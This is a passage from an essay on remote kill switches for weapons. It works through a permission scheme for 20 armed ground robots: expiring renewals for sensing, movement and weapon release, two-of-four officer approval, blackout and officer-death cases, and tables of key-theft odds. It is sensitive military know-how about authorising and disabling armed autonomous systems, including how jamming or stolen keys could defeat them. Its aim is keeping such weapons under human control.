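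Another of Schneier's readers asked what country would buy weapons that the United States could disarm at will. Zittrain concedes that many buyers would go elsewhere if the supplier controlled the switch. Stories of hidden switches already circulate. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) says that France could remotely shut down processors it made for exported military equipment, and Zittrain mentions a report that Britain obtained French codes to disable Argentina's missiles in the Falklands war. The public evidence for both is thin, but a buyer who cannot inspect the software has reason to worry. A disclosed switch that the buyer controls would answer much of this objection, if the buyer can verify that there is no second one.

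Zittrain also warns that governments may hand out more weapons because they trust the kill switch. If people who capture the weapons then learn to remove the switch, there will be more uncontrolled weapons than before.

### Three permissions for one fleet

Zittrain's idea of a remote kill switch suits a robot fleet better than tanks, because robots already need a communication link and shutting them down doesn't leave a crew unarmed in the middle of a fight. The fleet can also have several permissions instead of one. Suppose 20 armed ground robots watch a valley 30 km from their base and can drive at 10 km/h.

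| Function | Permission lasts | Who renews it, and how often | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 48 hours | Any operator, every 6 hours | The robot turns off its cameras and erases its pictures |
| Movement | 12 hours | The commander or a deputy, every hour | The robot stops and applies its brakes |
| Weapon release | 15 minutes | Any two of four officers, every 10 minutes | A separate circuit cuts power to the weapon |

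Each function has its own keys, and each renewal has an expiry time. Sensing stays enabled longest because a robot needs its cameras to drive home. Two officers must authorize arming the weapons, but either can withdraw the permission.

In a six-hour blackout, the weapons lose power 5 to 15 minutes after the link fails. The robots wait two hours and then take three hours to drive back, well within the 11 to 12 hours left on their movement permission. When contact returns, the weapons stay off until two officers have seen current pictures and approved them again.

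This leaves the fleet unable to fire for at least five and three-quarter hours, which gives an enemy who wants to cross the valley a strong reason to jam the link. Soldiers with their own weapons could defend the valley during that time. If the valley contains no civilians, two officers could also authorise the fleet in advance to fire within a marked area for six hours. The fleet could then keep defending the valley, but nobody could correct a mistake until the link returned.

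A PAL code must be kept secret because anyone who knows it can unlock the weapons that accept it. A signed renewal doesn't have to be secret, since a thief who copies it gains at most the minutes left before it expires. To make new renewals, the thief would need the signing keys.

A thief with the movement key could drive the robots away and keep renewing their permission. Expiry times would not prevent this, because the thief's renewals would be valid. The owners can replace the key every day and set an area limit that the movement key cannot change. A thief with one officer's weapon key could disarm the fleet but not fire. The table compares several rules for arming the weapons, assuming each officer is out of reach 10% of the time and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year.

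| Approvals needed | Time when enough officers are available | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 99.99% | 3.9% |
| Any two of four | 99.6% | 0.06% |
| Any three of four | 95% | 0.0004% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the four keys looks like the best compromise. The figures assume that absences and thefts are independent, so the officers should not share a bunker or keep their keys on one laptop.

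If the commander dies, the deputy renews the movement permission, and any two surviving officers can still arm the weapons. If only one officer survives, the robots can return but not fire. If none survive, the weapons lose power within 15 minutes, and the robots have at least 11 hours to return.

This works only if the officers have to confirm in person. A station that sends renewals automatically would keep the fleet armed even after everyone at the station had died. The robots also should not try to work out whether their commander has died, because jamming would stop the commander's messages too. A successor should have to present a valid key, which higher headquarters can issue in advance or send later.

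Advance authority also has a drawback, which *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes as authorising military action without knowing exactly when and how someone will use that authority. For this fleet, headquarters could give two officers at another base spare keys that work only in the valley and expire after a week.

An enemy could still disarm the robots by killing enough officers, the same danger that makes a coded lock unattractive to Britain. But this army would lose the use of 20 machine guns until someone with a key took over, which is far less serious than Britain losing its only nuclear deterrent.
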